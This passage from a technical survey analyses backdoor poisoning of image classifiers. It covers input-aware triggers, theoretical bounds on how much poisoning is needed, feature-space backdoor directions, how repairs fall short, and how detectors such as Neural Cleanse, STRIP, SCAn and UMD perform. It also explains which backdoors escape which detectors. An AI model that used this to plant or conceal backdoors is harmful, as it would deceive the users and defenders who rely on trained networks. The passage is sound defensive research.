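They train the classifier and the generator together. In each step, an image has a 10% chance of receiving its own pattern and the target label, a 10% chance of receiving another image's pattern and keeping its correct label, and an 80% chance of staying clean. A separate loss term penalises the generator for making similar patterns for different images, since it could otherwise produce the same pattern every time.

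Images with the wrong pattern work like cover images, except that the network's output has to depend on whether the pattern fits the image rather than whether the image belongs to the source class.

| Dataset | Accuracy on clean images | Success with the image's own pattern | Accuracy with another image's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.54% | 99.54% | 95.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
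| Traffic signs | 99.27% | 99.84% | 96.80% |

On CIFAR-10, the classifier assigned the target label to at most 11.84% of images with the wrong pattern. The true figure is probably lower, because the classifier also got 5.35% of clean images wrong. The test therefore confirms that most patterns don't transfer, although accuracy was 2 to 7 points lower with the wrong pattern than on clean images.

A network could not satisfy a strict reading of the definition. Two consecutive frames of a video are different images, but the generator will probably make nearly the same pattern for both, and either pattern should then work on either frame. Nguyen and Tran's requirement that patterns differ allows this, because the patterns only have to differ in proportion to the difference between the images.

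These failures don't reduce the backdoor region, because the trigger function A includes the generator. A(x) is always x with its own pattern, so x with another input's pattern isn't its triggered version. Patterns of this kind do make the backdoor harder to train. Tang and colleagues argue that the patterns have to carry more information, so the network has a more complicated relation to learn. In their experiments, the input-aware attack was almost as successful as BadNets with 500 poisoned images but only about half as successful with 25.

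### When can a network learn a trigger at all?

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) prove conditions under which an attack must succeed or cannot succeed. They consider a problem with two labels, where neither label is rare and some classifier in the learner's family makes no errors. The trigger must not change an image's true label. The attacker knows how the clean data are distributed and adds mislabelled, triggered examples to the training set. The learner then picks a classifier with as few training errors as possible. The attack succeeds if this classifier gives the target label to all but a small share ε of triggered inputs from the other class.

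The main positive result applies when the clean data leave some features unused. In the linear case, suppose all clean inputs lie in a flat subspace and the trigger η is at right angles to it. If the weights w classify clean inputs correctly, then w + cη does too for any number c, because η · x = 0 for every clean x. On a triggered input, the extra term raises the target's score by c‖η‖², where ‖η‖ is the length of η. Training can make c as large as necessary, so the gain can exceed every margin in the poisoned data without changing the score of any clean input.

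Manoj and Blum show that such an attack succeeds with high probability, 1 − δ, once the number of poisoned examples reaches the order of

(1/ε) × (VC + ln(1/δ))

VC is the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. The formula doesn't include the size of the clean training set, so the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs doesn't depend on it. These examples can therefore be a tiny share of a very large training set.

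The formula gives a sufficient number of poisoned examples, but real attacks need far fewer. Linear classifiers of CIFAR-10 images have a VC dimension of roughly 3,000, so the formula gives about 300,000 poisoned examples for a failure rate of 1%, ignoring constants. BadNets achieved that rate on a far more complex network with about 250. The theorem also doesn't identify which inputs make up the share ε.

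The attacker may not need to know which features are unused. Manoj and Blum prove that a random direction is very likely to work as a trigger if the input space has many more dimensions than the data occupy and the true classifier separates the classes by a clear gap.

They also prove that a trigger can be too small to work. Suppose some linear classifier separates the clean data with every input at least γ from the boundary, and the trigger moves an input by at most γ. The learner requires a score of at most −1 for the source class and at least +1 for the target class, using a weight vector no longer than 1/γ. Adding the trigger can change a score by at most (1/γ) × γ = 1, but moving a clean source input to the target class takes a change of at least 2. With enough clean and poisoned examples, the learner cannot fit them all, and the remaining training errors reveal the contamination.

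Manoj and Blum generalise these results with the *memorization capacity*, which counts how many separate sets of unusual inputs a learner can label arbitrarily without changing its predictions on ordinary data. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates the consequences. If the capacity for triggered inputs is above zero, a successful attack exists, and a capacity of k allows k attacks with different triggers at once. If it is zero, no attack can meet the conditions. A linear classifier has zero capacity when the clean data fill the whole space, because any change to its boundary would change its predictions on some clean inputs.

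Wang, Kundu and colleagues study how far the trigger has to move an image away from ordinary data. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, also assume two labels, but their trigger adds the same pattern η to inputs of any class, and a share ρ of the training set is poisoned. They assume that inputs become rarer the further they lie from the average of their class. For absolute error, their upper bound on the average error on triggered inputs takes the form

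(R + h) / ρ

R is the model's average error on the poisoned training distribution, which usually shrinks with more data. The term h is the probability that a clean input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured along the trigger's direction. The bound holds only if the trigger is long enough relative to the distance between the two classes in that direction.

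The term h measures the overlap between clean and triggered inputs. If many clean inputs lie where the trigger moves other inputs, the training set contains both labels in the same place, and no learner can classify both correctly. The overlap is smaller when the trigger is longer or points in a direction along which clean data hardly vary. If clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length along it will succeed.

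Wang and colleagues call an attack successful only if its error shrinks as fast as a benign model's, which falls as a power of n, the number of training examples. For normally distributed data, the overlap falls exponentially with the squared length of the trigger, so the squared length of the best trigger must grow at least in proportion to ln n. A trigger that is too short by this standard could still flip most inputs.

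A test of the theory used 100 random points in two overlapping clouds, with triggers of three lengths and five directions. The error on triggered points was lowest when the trigger pointed at right angles to the line between the two clouds, which was also the direction in which the points varied least. On CIFAR-10, a BadNets patch with a pixel value of 15 out of 255 succeeded 87% of the time, and one with a value of 30 succeeded 99% of the time. The training and test patches matched in both cases, so the fainter patch failed more often because it was harder to learn.

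## What does the backdoor region look like inside the network?

A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, before it picks a label. In a backdoored network, the trigger moves an image's features to a place where the network gives the target label. At some layers, it moves the features of most images in nearly the same direction. It is less clear whether the features of triggered images end up in a region separate from those of genuine target-class images.

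### Features and the last layer

Every layer of a network has its own feature space, but most studies look at the layer just before the scores. *Demon in the Variant* calls the output of this layer R(x). In the standard image classifier ResNet-18, R(x) is a list of 512 numbers, so each image becomes a point z in a space of 512 dimensions. The last layer then computes a score for each label k:

score_k = w_k · z + b_k

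The network gives the target label t wherever

(w_t − w_k) · z + b_t − b_k > 0 for every other label k

Each of these conditions cuts the space in two along a flat boundary, so the target's decision region at this layer is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A stop sign with a sticker and a speed-limit sign may have very different features, but if both get the label "speed limit", no decision boundary separates them. Any border between a backdoor region and the rest of the target's region therefore has to be defined by where the images lie in this space, because both parts have the same label.

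### Triggered images in two dimensions

Researchers usually view such a space by projecting it onto two dimensions. The common method, principal component analysis, keeps the two directions in which the points vary most and discards the rest. *Demon in the Variant* used it on the traffic-sign networks.

Without cover images, the triggered signs formed a group apart from the genuine signs of the target class, although the network gave both the same label. In one such network, triggered signs from two source classes largely overlapped. The trigger seems to have determined most of what the last layers computed, whatever sign it was on. Cover images make the backdoor source-specific, and with them the triggered signs mingled with the genuine ones in the visualization. The researchers concluded that the features of a triggered image then depend much more on the content of the sign.

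Two groups that are separate in such a picture are also separate in the full space, because projection can bring points closer together but can't move them apart. Overlap in the picture is much weaker evidence that the groups overlap in the full space, since they may differ in a direction that the method discarded.

For example, suppose each image has three features. Within every class, the first two have a standard deviation of 10 and the third has a standard deviation of 1. The third feature averages 0 for genuine target images and 6 for triggered images. With equal numbers of both, its variance across the two groups combined is 10, compared with 100 for each of the other features. The picture therefore keeps only the first two features, in which the groups overlap completely. But a cut at 3 on the third feature would put only about 0.1% of the images in the wrong group.

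The picture also depends on the proportion of images with the trigger. Suppose the averages were 30 apart instead of 6. With equal numbers of clean and triggered images, the third feature would have a variance of 226, so the method would keep it and the two groups would look separate. If only 2% of the images had the trigger, the variance would be about 19, so the method would discard the feature and the groups would look mixed.

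*Demon in the Variant* itself separates the mingled groups by using more information. It treats the features of an image as the sum of two parts:

R(x) = μ + ε

Here μ is typical of the image's class, and ε covers variations such as lighting and angle. The researchers assume that ε has the same distribution in every class, so they can estimate it from clean images of all the signs. They then look for two values of μ within a single class, one for genuine images and one for triggered ones, and compare them along the direction

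v = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

where S is the covariance matrix of ε, which records how much the features vary within a class. Multiplying by its inverse gives little weight to features that vary widely in every class. In the three-feature example, a difference in the third feature counts 100 times as much as an equal difference in the first. So the source-specific backdoor did leave a trace in feature space, but not in the two directions that the picture used.

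### A region and a direction

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (March 2026) defines the backdoor region in feature space, whereas Tang and colleagues define it as a set of inputs. It splits the network into a part φ that computes features and a part g that turns them into a label. The backdoor region R_t is then a set of features that satisfies

R_t ⊆ {z : g(z) = t}

This makes R_t a part of the target's decision region, but the formula does not specify which part. The paper also defines a *backdoor direction*, d, which points from the average features of clean images, μ_clean, to the average features of the same images with the trigger, μ_trig:

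d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

Dividing the difference by its length gives d a length of 1. Calculating d requires the trigger, so d is a tool for studying a known backdoor.

Later, the paper replaces the ⊆ with an equals sign, which makes R_t the target's entire decision region. If the target is "aeroplane", the backdoor region then includes every genuine aeroplane that the network recognises, even in a network that nobody has attacked. This conflicts with the paper's statement that clean networks have no inherent backdoor region, which it bases on their chance-level response to the original triggers.

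The first version is more useful, but it needs a rule for which points belong to R_t. One option would be to include only the points in the target's decision region that are closer to the triggered images than to genuine images of the target class. This would pick out a distinct group for a source-agnostic backdoor like the one in the traffic-sign picture, but it would work for a source-specific backdoor only if the distance measure gives little weight to ordinary variation within a class.

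### Moving along the direction

To check that d captures the backdoor, the researchers took 100 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 with a BadNets patch backdoor. They computed each image's clean features and moved them along d without adding the trigger to the image:

z(α) = φ(x) + α s d

Here s is the distance between the image's clean and triggered features, so α = 1 moves the features as far as the trigger does. The paper's formula leaves out s, but its description requires it. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% at α = 0 to about 90% at α = 0.6 and nearly 100% at α = 1. For α between 0.3 and 0.7, the probability varied widely from image to image.

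The researchers used 100 clean images that the network classified correctly. If about seven of them truly belonged to the target class, those alone would produce the starting average of about 7%, so this value doesn't mean that the network was unsure about clean images.

The variation in the middle is what one would expect if images differ in their margins, as in the earlier model of why triggers fail. With two labels, let m be the margin by which the correct label leads, and let G be the amount by which the full movement raises the target's score relative to it. The probability of the target label is then

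p(α) = 1 / (1 + exp(m − αG))

With G = 10, three images with different margins respond as follows:

| Margin | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 73% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| 4 | 2% | 27% | 73% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 | 0.1% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 95% |

The three images are furthest apart in the middle of the range, even though the movement adds the same amount to each target score.

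The test has a weakness. Because the last layer is linear, the formula gives a similar S-shaped curve for any direction that favours the target label over the others. Moving from clean images of other classes towards genuine aeroplanes should also raise the probability of "aeroplane" to nearly 100%, even in a network without a backdoor. The researchers report no such comparison. Their result does suggest that one average direction works for most images, which was not guaranteed. But that direction may consist partly of the features the network uses to recognise genuine aeroplanes.

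### Removing the direction from a network

A harder test is to remove the direction and see what the network loses. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, did this with a newer kind of classifier. A vision transformer cuts an image into squares, computes features for each square, and collects what it needs for the label in an extra set of features called the class token. The researchers also calculated the average difference between triggered and clean features. They then changed the weight matrices W that feed into the network's running features:

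W_new = W − r rᵀ W

where r is the backdoor direction with length 1. After this change, those matrices can no longer add anything to the features along r. The table gives averages for the 33 networks whose backdoors worked at least 90% of the time.

| Dataset | Networks | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 93.9% |
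| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 78.6% | 78.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 70.7% | 70.4% |

The higher figure for CIFAR-100 comes from the blended trigger, which survived the change. Every other attack fell below 5%.

On CIFAR-10, r must mostly represent the trigger, because removing it lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. If r were simply the direction of the target class, removing it should have stopped the network from recognising that class, and accuracy would have fallen by nearly 10 points. The results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are inconclusive. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 and 0.3 points, but one class makes up just 1% and 0.5% of their test images, so the networks could have lost most of their accuracy on the target class. Measuring accuracy on that class alone would have shown directly whether they had.

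Karayalçin and colleagues also added the direction to clean images and subtracted it from triggered ones, at a single layer chosen for each network. Adding it to the features of every square and the class token gave 93.7% of clean images the target label, almost as many as the trigger did. Subtracting it restored the correct label for only 53.8% of triggered images. Subtraction worked less well partly because the trigger damages the picture, and partly because of how features change from layer to layer.

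### Where the shift is the same for every image

Subtracting a trigger's effect from the features works far better at some layers than at others. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) measured the average shift from clean to triggered features across 100 pairs of images. They then subtracted this shift from the features of triggered images at one of five places in a network, either after the first layer or after one of the four blocks of layers that follow. The table gives the share of triggered CIFAR-10 images that the network then classified correctly. Without the correction, the share was at most 5.3%.

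| Trigger | Clean accuracy | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 91.8% | 91.1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.3% | 78.6% |
| Blended | 93.6% | 93.0% | 90.2% | 78.8% | 67.6% | 50.6% |
| WaNet (warping) | 91.2% | 13.3% | 7.3% | 89.7% | 87.4% | 60.0% |
| Input-aware | 91.3% | 2.7% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 22.4% | 88.1% |

A patch or a blended picture puts the same pattern into every image, so the first layers respond to it in much the same way each time. A warp changes pixels differently in each picture, and an input-aware pattern is new for every image. With these triggers, the features share a common shift only after several layers. Ahlers and colleagues found that the best layer depended mainly on the attack and was similar across datasets and networks.

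Ahlers and colleagues suggest that the decline in the last block has a different cause, which is that later layers discard the image's original content. In an extreme case, every triggered image would end up at the same point c, whatever its original class. Images from a class with average features μ_k would then move by c − μ_k on average, and the average shift over all classes would be c − μ̄, where μ̄ is the average of the μ_k. Subtracting that shift from any triggered image's features would give μ̄, so the network would give all these images the same label. Adding the shift to clean images could still send most of them to the target label.

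The blended trigger, with 50.6% of labels restored after the last block, seems to fall between a complete collapse and a common shift. The overlap of different source classes in the traffic-sign picture also fits a partial collapse. A test that adds the direction only near the end of the network, as in the experiment with 100 images, can't distinguish a common shift from a collapse.

### Other patterns after a repair

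If many different patterns can push features in the backdoor direction, removing a network's response to one trigger may not remove the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* calls such patterns *alternative triggers*. The researchers repaired backdoored ResNet-18 networks with two existing methods, BAN, which retrains the network while disturbing its internal activations, and NAD, which retrains it to imitate the activations of a clean network. They then tested the original trigger and a set of other patterns on CIFAR-10.

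| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Other patterns after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Other patterns after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blended | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

A trigger with no effect would score about 10% if the test included images of the target class. The repairs therefore removed nearly all of the original trigger's effect, except for the input-aware backdoor after BAN. The other patterns still produced the target label most of the time. The paper concludes that the backdoor region remains after the repair and that defenders should remove the region instead of the trigger.

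The evidence doesn't establish this, because each of the other patterns was made for one image and one network. Such patterns are adversarial examples, which also exist for networks that nobody has attacked. Tao and colleagues define backdoors in a way that excludes patterns made separately for each image, for the same reason. Before attributing the high success rates after either repair to a surviving backdoor, we would need to know how often the same search succeeds on a clean network. If it succeeded 80% of the time there too, the repaired networks would be no worse than clean ones.

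The paper and its appendix report no such search. The researchers tested clean networks only with the original triggers, which produced the target label about as often as chance. The missing comparison is more important because ordinary adversarial examples, made without using the backdoor direction, also reached the target label 98.2% of the time on the unrepaired CIFAR-10 network with the BadNets backdoor.

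The paper does report that successful patterns moved the features along d. This is only weak evidence, because d strongly raises the target label's score. Any other change that raises the score, such as making an image look more like an aeroplane to the network, will also tend to move the features partly along d. The paper also defines an alternative trigger by how often it produces the target label, without checking where in the target's region the features end up.

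The need for a clean baseline also appears in theory. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) studies a simplified problem with two classes. For a linear classifier trained without poisoned data, the paper calculates the clean accuracy and the trigger's success rate as

accuracy = Φ(S), success rate = Φ(−S − αTρ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, S is the strength of the difference between the classes, αT is the strength of the trigger, and ρ measures how closely the trigger's direction matches that difference. With S = 2, the classifier is right 97.7% of the time. A trigger at right angles to the difference (ρ = 0) succeeds 2.3% of the time, the same as the ordinary error rate. If αTρ is −4, the trigger succeeds 97.7% of the time without any poisoning. The paper does not count this as a backdoor, and the same reasoning applies to a pattern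 that works after a repair.

### Evidence from comparisons with clean networks

An older experiment, in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020), did include clean classifiers. Volunteers who didn't know the original triggers made patches for classifiers from the TrojAI programme. Each patch had to work on many images, unlike the patterns in the repair experiment. The volunteers' patches succeeded 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 6% of the time on clean ones. Randomly chosen patches succeeded 8% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 3% on clean ones.

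Sun and colleagues also made their own patches for networks that sort ImageNet photographs into five classes. On a network with a BadNets backdoor, their best patch succeeded 89.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the original trigger. Poisoning had therefore made these networks respond to patches that looked quite different from the one in the training data.

This is better evidence that a backdoor extends beyond its trigger, although it comes from a small study of old networks, in which only five people made the 97% patches. The 6% rate also doesn't rule out patches that work well on clean networks, and Tao and colleagues later found some that worked on over 90% of images. Sun and colleagues didn't compare the features that the old and new patches produced, which may differ even though both lead to the target label.

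Karayalçin and colleagues studied those routes in vision transformers. They made adversarial examples from clean CIFAR-100 images, without aiming for a particular wrong label, and kept those that the network gave the target label. In networks with a WaNet backdoor, or a BPP backdoor, whose trigger slightly coarsens the colours, these examples shifted the features in a similar direction to the trigger by the middle layers. With the BadNets patch, the similarity rose only in the final layers, where images with the same label should become more alike anyway. Faint adversarial changes may therefore use the same mechanism as a faint trigger, but there is little sign that they use the same mechanism as a visible patch.

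These examples also rarely reached the target label. About 5% reached it with BadNets and WaNet at the higher poisoning rates, and similar shares reached some other classes. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, the target was among the labels such examples reached least often. The paper explains that the backdoor region isn't close to most clean images, so a small change usually crosses some other boundary first.

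Separate evidence suggests that repairs leave part of a backdoor in place. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) compared the internal activations of repaired networks with those of clean and backdoored ones. The repaired networks' activations remained much closer to those of the backdoored networks, even when the original trigger had almost stopped working.

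A backdoor also responds to fewer other patterns when it requires a closer match to the original trigger. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023) call the strictness of this requirement *exclusivity* in *BELT*.

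## Is a backdoor that works on one class harder to detect?

A backdoor confined to one source class is much harder to find with detectors designed for triggers that work on almost any image. In a test on 1,376 networks, Neural Cleanse, a well-known early detector, found only 6.5% of the target labels. Detectors that compare features across classes, or search each pair of classes separately, have done much better. It is less clear whether the size of the region explains the difference, because the main studies also differ in their triggers, cover images and amounts of poisoned data.

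### Searching for a trigger that works on every class

Neural Cleanse dates from 2019. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, explain how it works. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to images from all the other classes. The size of a patch is the sum of its mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels it covers. The method then uses an *anomaly index* to check whether the smallest patch is unusually small:

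AI = |min(L) − med(L)| / (1.4826 × MAD)

L is the list of patch sizes, med(L) is their median, and MAD is the median distance of the sizes from that median. The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. If the index is above 2, Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor and identifies the label with the small patch as the target.

For example, suppose a network has ten labels, and nine of them need patches of 85, 90, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 110 and 115 pixels. If the tenth label is the target of a source-agnostic backdoor, a 20-pixel patch may be enough to flip every other class to it. The median size is then 99 pixels, the MAD is 7.5 and the anomaly index is 7.1.

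A source-specific trigger produces no such outlier. A sticker that turns stop signs into speed limits has little effect on warning signs, so the search has to find a patch that works on warning signs too. It may end up with an 88-pixel patch that looks like a speed-limit sign. The smallest of the ten patches then has 85 pixels and belongs to a clean label, and the anomaly index is only 1.3.

*Demon in the Variant* tested Neural Cleanse on traffic signs, with 32 networks for each of the 43 possible target labels. Each network had one source class, and its training set contained about 800 poisoned images and 400 cover images from two other classes. With the usual threshold of 2, Neural Cleanse flagged 3,185 labels, but only 89 were real targets, so its recall was 6.5% and its precision was 2.8%.

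Random guessing would have done almost as well. Each network has one target among 43 labels, so 3,185 random flags would have found about 74 targets, a precision of 2.3%. Neural Cleanse flagged 5.4% of the clean labels, more than two per network, so anyone relying on it would usually have suspected the wrong class.

*Demon in the Variant* also reports that Neural Cleanse finds a trigger more easily when the trigger flips a larger share of images from all classes. This is fairly direct evidence that the size of the region where a backdoor actually works affects detection, at least for Neural Cleanse.

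However, Neural Cleanse can fail for other reasons. Qiu and colleagues tested it on source-agnostic backdoors with a small patch, which it should find easily. Across eight combinations of four large network designs and two datasets, it told the clean network from the backdoored one only once. They also proved that it can never work when there are only two labels. The median size of the patches it reconstructs for the two labels lies halfway between their sizes, so both are equally far from it and the index is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67.

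The traffic-sign result is still convincing because the researchers also trained 1,376 source-agnostic networks under similar conditions. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of the target labels, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 9.4% of the clean labels in the source-agnostic networks and 95.3% in the source-specific ones.

### Testing images one at a time

Other early detectors examine each incoming image instead of the network. STRIP blends the image with each of a set of other images and checks how much the predicted label varies. Blends of a clean image get many different labels, but blends of an image with a source-agnostic trigger should keep getting the target label, because the trigger is still visible. SentiNet cuts out the part of an image that most affects its label and pastes it onto other images. If the pasted part gives them all the same wrong label, it is probably a trigger.

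Both methods depend on the trigger working on other content. The table shows how often each detector in *Demon in the Variant* wrongly flagged clean classes or images when set to catch 95% of the backdoored ones. Neural Cleanse and activation clustering, which looks for two clusters of features within a class, flag whole classes, while STRIP and SentiNet flag single images.

| Detector | Signs, source-agnostic | Signs, source-specific | CIFAR-10, source-agnostic | CIFAR-10, source-specific |
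|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| SentiNet | 0.08% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
| STRIP | 1.8% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| STRIP, given the source class | – | 54.2% | – | 11.3% |
| SCAn, whole classes | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn, single images | 0.20% | 0.32% | 0.19% | 0.47% |

STRIP did better on CIFAR-10 than on traffic signs, probably because CIFAR-10 has fewer classes. STRIP blends the input with other images, and a source-specific trigger is more likely to work when the other image is also from the source class. If STRIP picks 100 images at random from equally common classes, about ten come from the source class in CIFAR-10, but only two or three do in the traffic-sign dataset, which has 43 classes.

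The researchers therefore gave STRIP the source class, which a real user would not know, and blended every incoming image only with images from that class. STRIP still wrongly flagged 54.2% of clean traffic signs. The researchers explain that blending two images destroys some of the features that identify the source class. A simpler reason may also be that STRIP flags images whose label stays the same across blends, and if every added image shows a stop sign, even a clean warning sign may consistently get the label "stop".

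### Finding two groups in one class

*Demon in the Variant* introduced SCAn, which detects backdoors without trying to reconstruct a trigger. It looks for a class that contains two groups of images, as the target class should if it holds both genuine and poisoned images. Activation clustering has the same aim but examines each class separately, whereas SCAn first learns from all the classes how much images normally vary.

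As before, the method splits an image's features into a part typical of its class, the *identity*, and a *variation*. It has five steps:

1. Run a set of clean images and the whole training set through the network, and record the features of each image.
2. Use the clean images to estimate how identities differ between classes and how features vary within a class. The algorithm for this, called expectation-maximisation, alternates between estimating the two parts and updating the statistics that describe them.
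3. For each class in the training set, estimate a single identity μ, as if the class were clean.
4. Split the same class into two groups with identities μ₁ and μ₂. The split starts at random, and the method then alternates between estimating the identities and moving each image to the group it fits better.
5. Test whether two groups describe the class much better than one.

The last step is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the observed features are under each description. The test statistic is

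J = Σ [ (r − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μⱼ) ]

Here r is an image's features, μⱼ is the identity of its group, S is the covariance matrix of the variation, and the sum runs over all images in the class. Each term is the reduction in an image's squared distance from its centre when the class is allowed two centres instead of one. S⁻¹ rescales the distances so that one unit is a typical amount of variation.

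For example, suppose a class has 1,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the two groups are 6 units apart. J is about 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 6² = 3,240. A clean class also has a positive J, because two centres always fit at least as well as one. Cutting a normal distribution in half gives a J of about 640 for 1,000 images. SCAn therefore compares each class with the others, using the median and the MAD as Neural Cleanse does, and flags any class that scores above about 7.4. If J in the clean classes typically varies by 50 around 640, the poisoned class scores 52.

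SCAn found source-specific backdoors with very few false alarms. It also worked with four triggers on traffic signs, ImageNet photographs and faces, where the target classes scored orders of magnitude higher than the others. Most of these experiments used a clean set one-tenth the size of the dataset, but 0.3% of the dataset was enough in a further test. The method still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were poisoned.

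SCAn assumes that the variation has the same distribution in every class. This is reasonable for faces and traffic signs, since a smile or a shadow changes any face or sign in much the same way. The assumption seems less natural for CIFAR-10, where photographs of frogs and trucks vary for different reasons, although SCAn worked well there too.

A bigger limitation is that SCAn needs triggered images to examine. Someone who downloads a trained network without its training data has only clean images, so SCAn has no second group to find. When SCAn checks incoming images one at a time, the researchers estimate that it needs about 50 triggered images before it can reliably recognise more.

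Tang and colleagues later tested SCAn on CIFAR-10 networks, half of them clean and half with a backdoor that had one source class. SCAn classified all the networks correctly for BadNets and SIG, but only 74% for the input-aware attack, 70% for the Wasserstein attack and 63% for TSA. Guessing would give 50%. The Wasserstein attack brings the features of triggered images close to those of clean ones, so SCAn has less of a difference to detect.

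### Searching each pair of classes

UMD, the method of Xiang and colleagues, can examine a trained network without its training data. It also reconstructs triggers, but it searches separately for each pair of a source class s and a target class t, using only clean images from s. The search can therefore find triggers that don't work on every class.

The drawback of checking every pair of classes is the number of searches. A network with K classes has K(K − 1) pairs, which is 90 for CIFAR-10 and 1,806 for the 43 traffic signs, while Neural Cleanse needs only 10 and 43 searches. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neural Cleanse took 383 seconds per CIFAR-10 network and 4,383 seconds per traffic-sign network. At the same speed per search, checking every pair would take about an hour for CIFAR-10 and 51 hours for traffic signs. A search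 over one class may be faster, since UMD uses only 10 or 20 images per class, but Xiang and colleagues run two kinds of search on each network, one for patches and one for faint patterns.

A small trigger for one pair of classes also doesn't prove that an attacker planted a backdoor, because clean networks have inherent backdoors between some pairs. A simpler version of UMD that looks only at trigger size wrongly flagged all ten clean networks.

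UMD therefore also tests whether a trigger found for one pair works on another. *Transferability* from pair a to pair b is the share of images from b's source class that a's trigger sends to b's target class. If an attacker's patch turns both 7s and 4s into 1s, a search on 7s should recover something close to the patch, which should work on 4s too. A pattern that relies on the resemblance between 7s and 1s is less likely to work on 4s.

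Once the searches are done, measuring transferability takes little compute. With 90 triggers and 10 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, the network classifies only 9,000 images.

UMD then looks for a group of pairs whose triggers work well on one another but not on pairs outside the group. It starts with the two pairs that have the highest transferability and adds others one at a time. Finally, it checks whether the triggers in the best group are unusually small compared with those of the remaining N pairs. The threshold is

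θ = Φ⁻¹(0.95^(1/N))

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The threshold is about 3.2 for CIFAR-10 and 4.0 for the traffic signs. It has to rise with the number of pairs because, with hundreds of clean pairs, some would exceed a fixed threshold of 2 by chance.

The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 networks that each of three detectors classified correctly. K-ARM is an improved version of Neural Cleanse that divides its computation among many candidate triggers. Each backdoor row covers 20 networks.

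| Networks | Neural Cleanse | K-ARM | UMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one backdoor | 55% | 100% | 90% |
| Two source-target pairs | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Five pairs | 20% | 70% | 95% |
| Eight pairs | 30% | 65% | 85% |
| All-to-all backdoor | 30% | 45% | 95% |
| No backdoor | 60% | – | 90% |

K-ARM has no separate result for clean networks because the researchers chose its threshold using networks they already knew to be clean or backdoored. They did not use such networks for Neural Cleanse or UMD.

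UMD also found eight of ten backdoors with a single source-target pair. With only ten networks, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 49% to 94%. UMD relies here on the trigger also working on other classes, so the rate could be lower for a backdoor whose trigger works on them less often.

### Backdoor distance

Tang and colleagues approach detection more generally, by asking how different a backdoored network's task is from a benign one's. They describe a task as a probability distribution over pairs of an input and a label. The benign task consists of ordinary images with their usual labels, and the backdoor task adds triggered images with the target label. The *backdoor distance* between the two distributions is

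d = max over h of { E_backdoor[h(x, y)] − E_benign[h(x, y)] }

where h is any rule that gives each pair a score between 0 and 1, and E stands for the average score under a distribution. The distance is 0 if the tasks are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Statisticians call it the total variation distance.

The attacker chooses a number β, which sets how common triggered images are relative to the clean images they came from. The probabilities then add up to

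Z = 1 − Pr(A(B)) + β Pr(B)

so each has to be divided by Z. Pr(B) and Pr(A(B)) are the probabilities of the backdoor region and the triggered set, as before. Tang and colleagues prove that, for reasonable values of β,

d ≤ (β/Z) Pr(B)

The right-hand side is the share of triggered images in the backdoor task. The distance can't be larger, because only these images are more common in the backdoor task than in the benign one. If the trigger almost never occurs in ordinary photographs, Pr(A(B)) is close to zero and the distance equals the bound.

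Tang and colleagues then divide by the size of the region to define α:

α = d / Pr(B)

This lets them compare attacks whose regions differ in size. For ten equally common classes, β = 0.1 and a negligible Pr(A(B)), the values are:

| | Source-agnostic | Source-specific, one class |
|---|---|---|
| Pr(B) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Z | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| Backdoor distance d | 0.083 | 0.0099 |
| α | 0.092 | 0.099 |

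The source-agnostic backdoor's distance is about eight times that of the source-specific backdoor. Someone drawing random examples from the source-agnostic backdoor's task would find a triggered image after about 12 draws on average, compared with 101 for the source-specific backdoor. But the two backdoors have almost the same α, which is slightly higher for the source-specific one.

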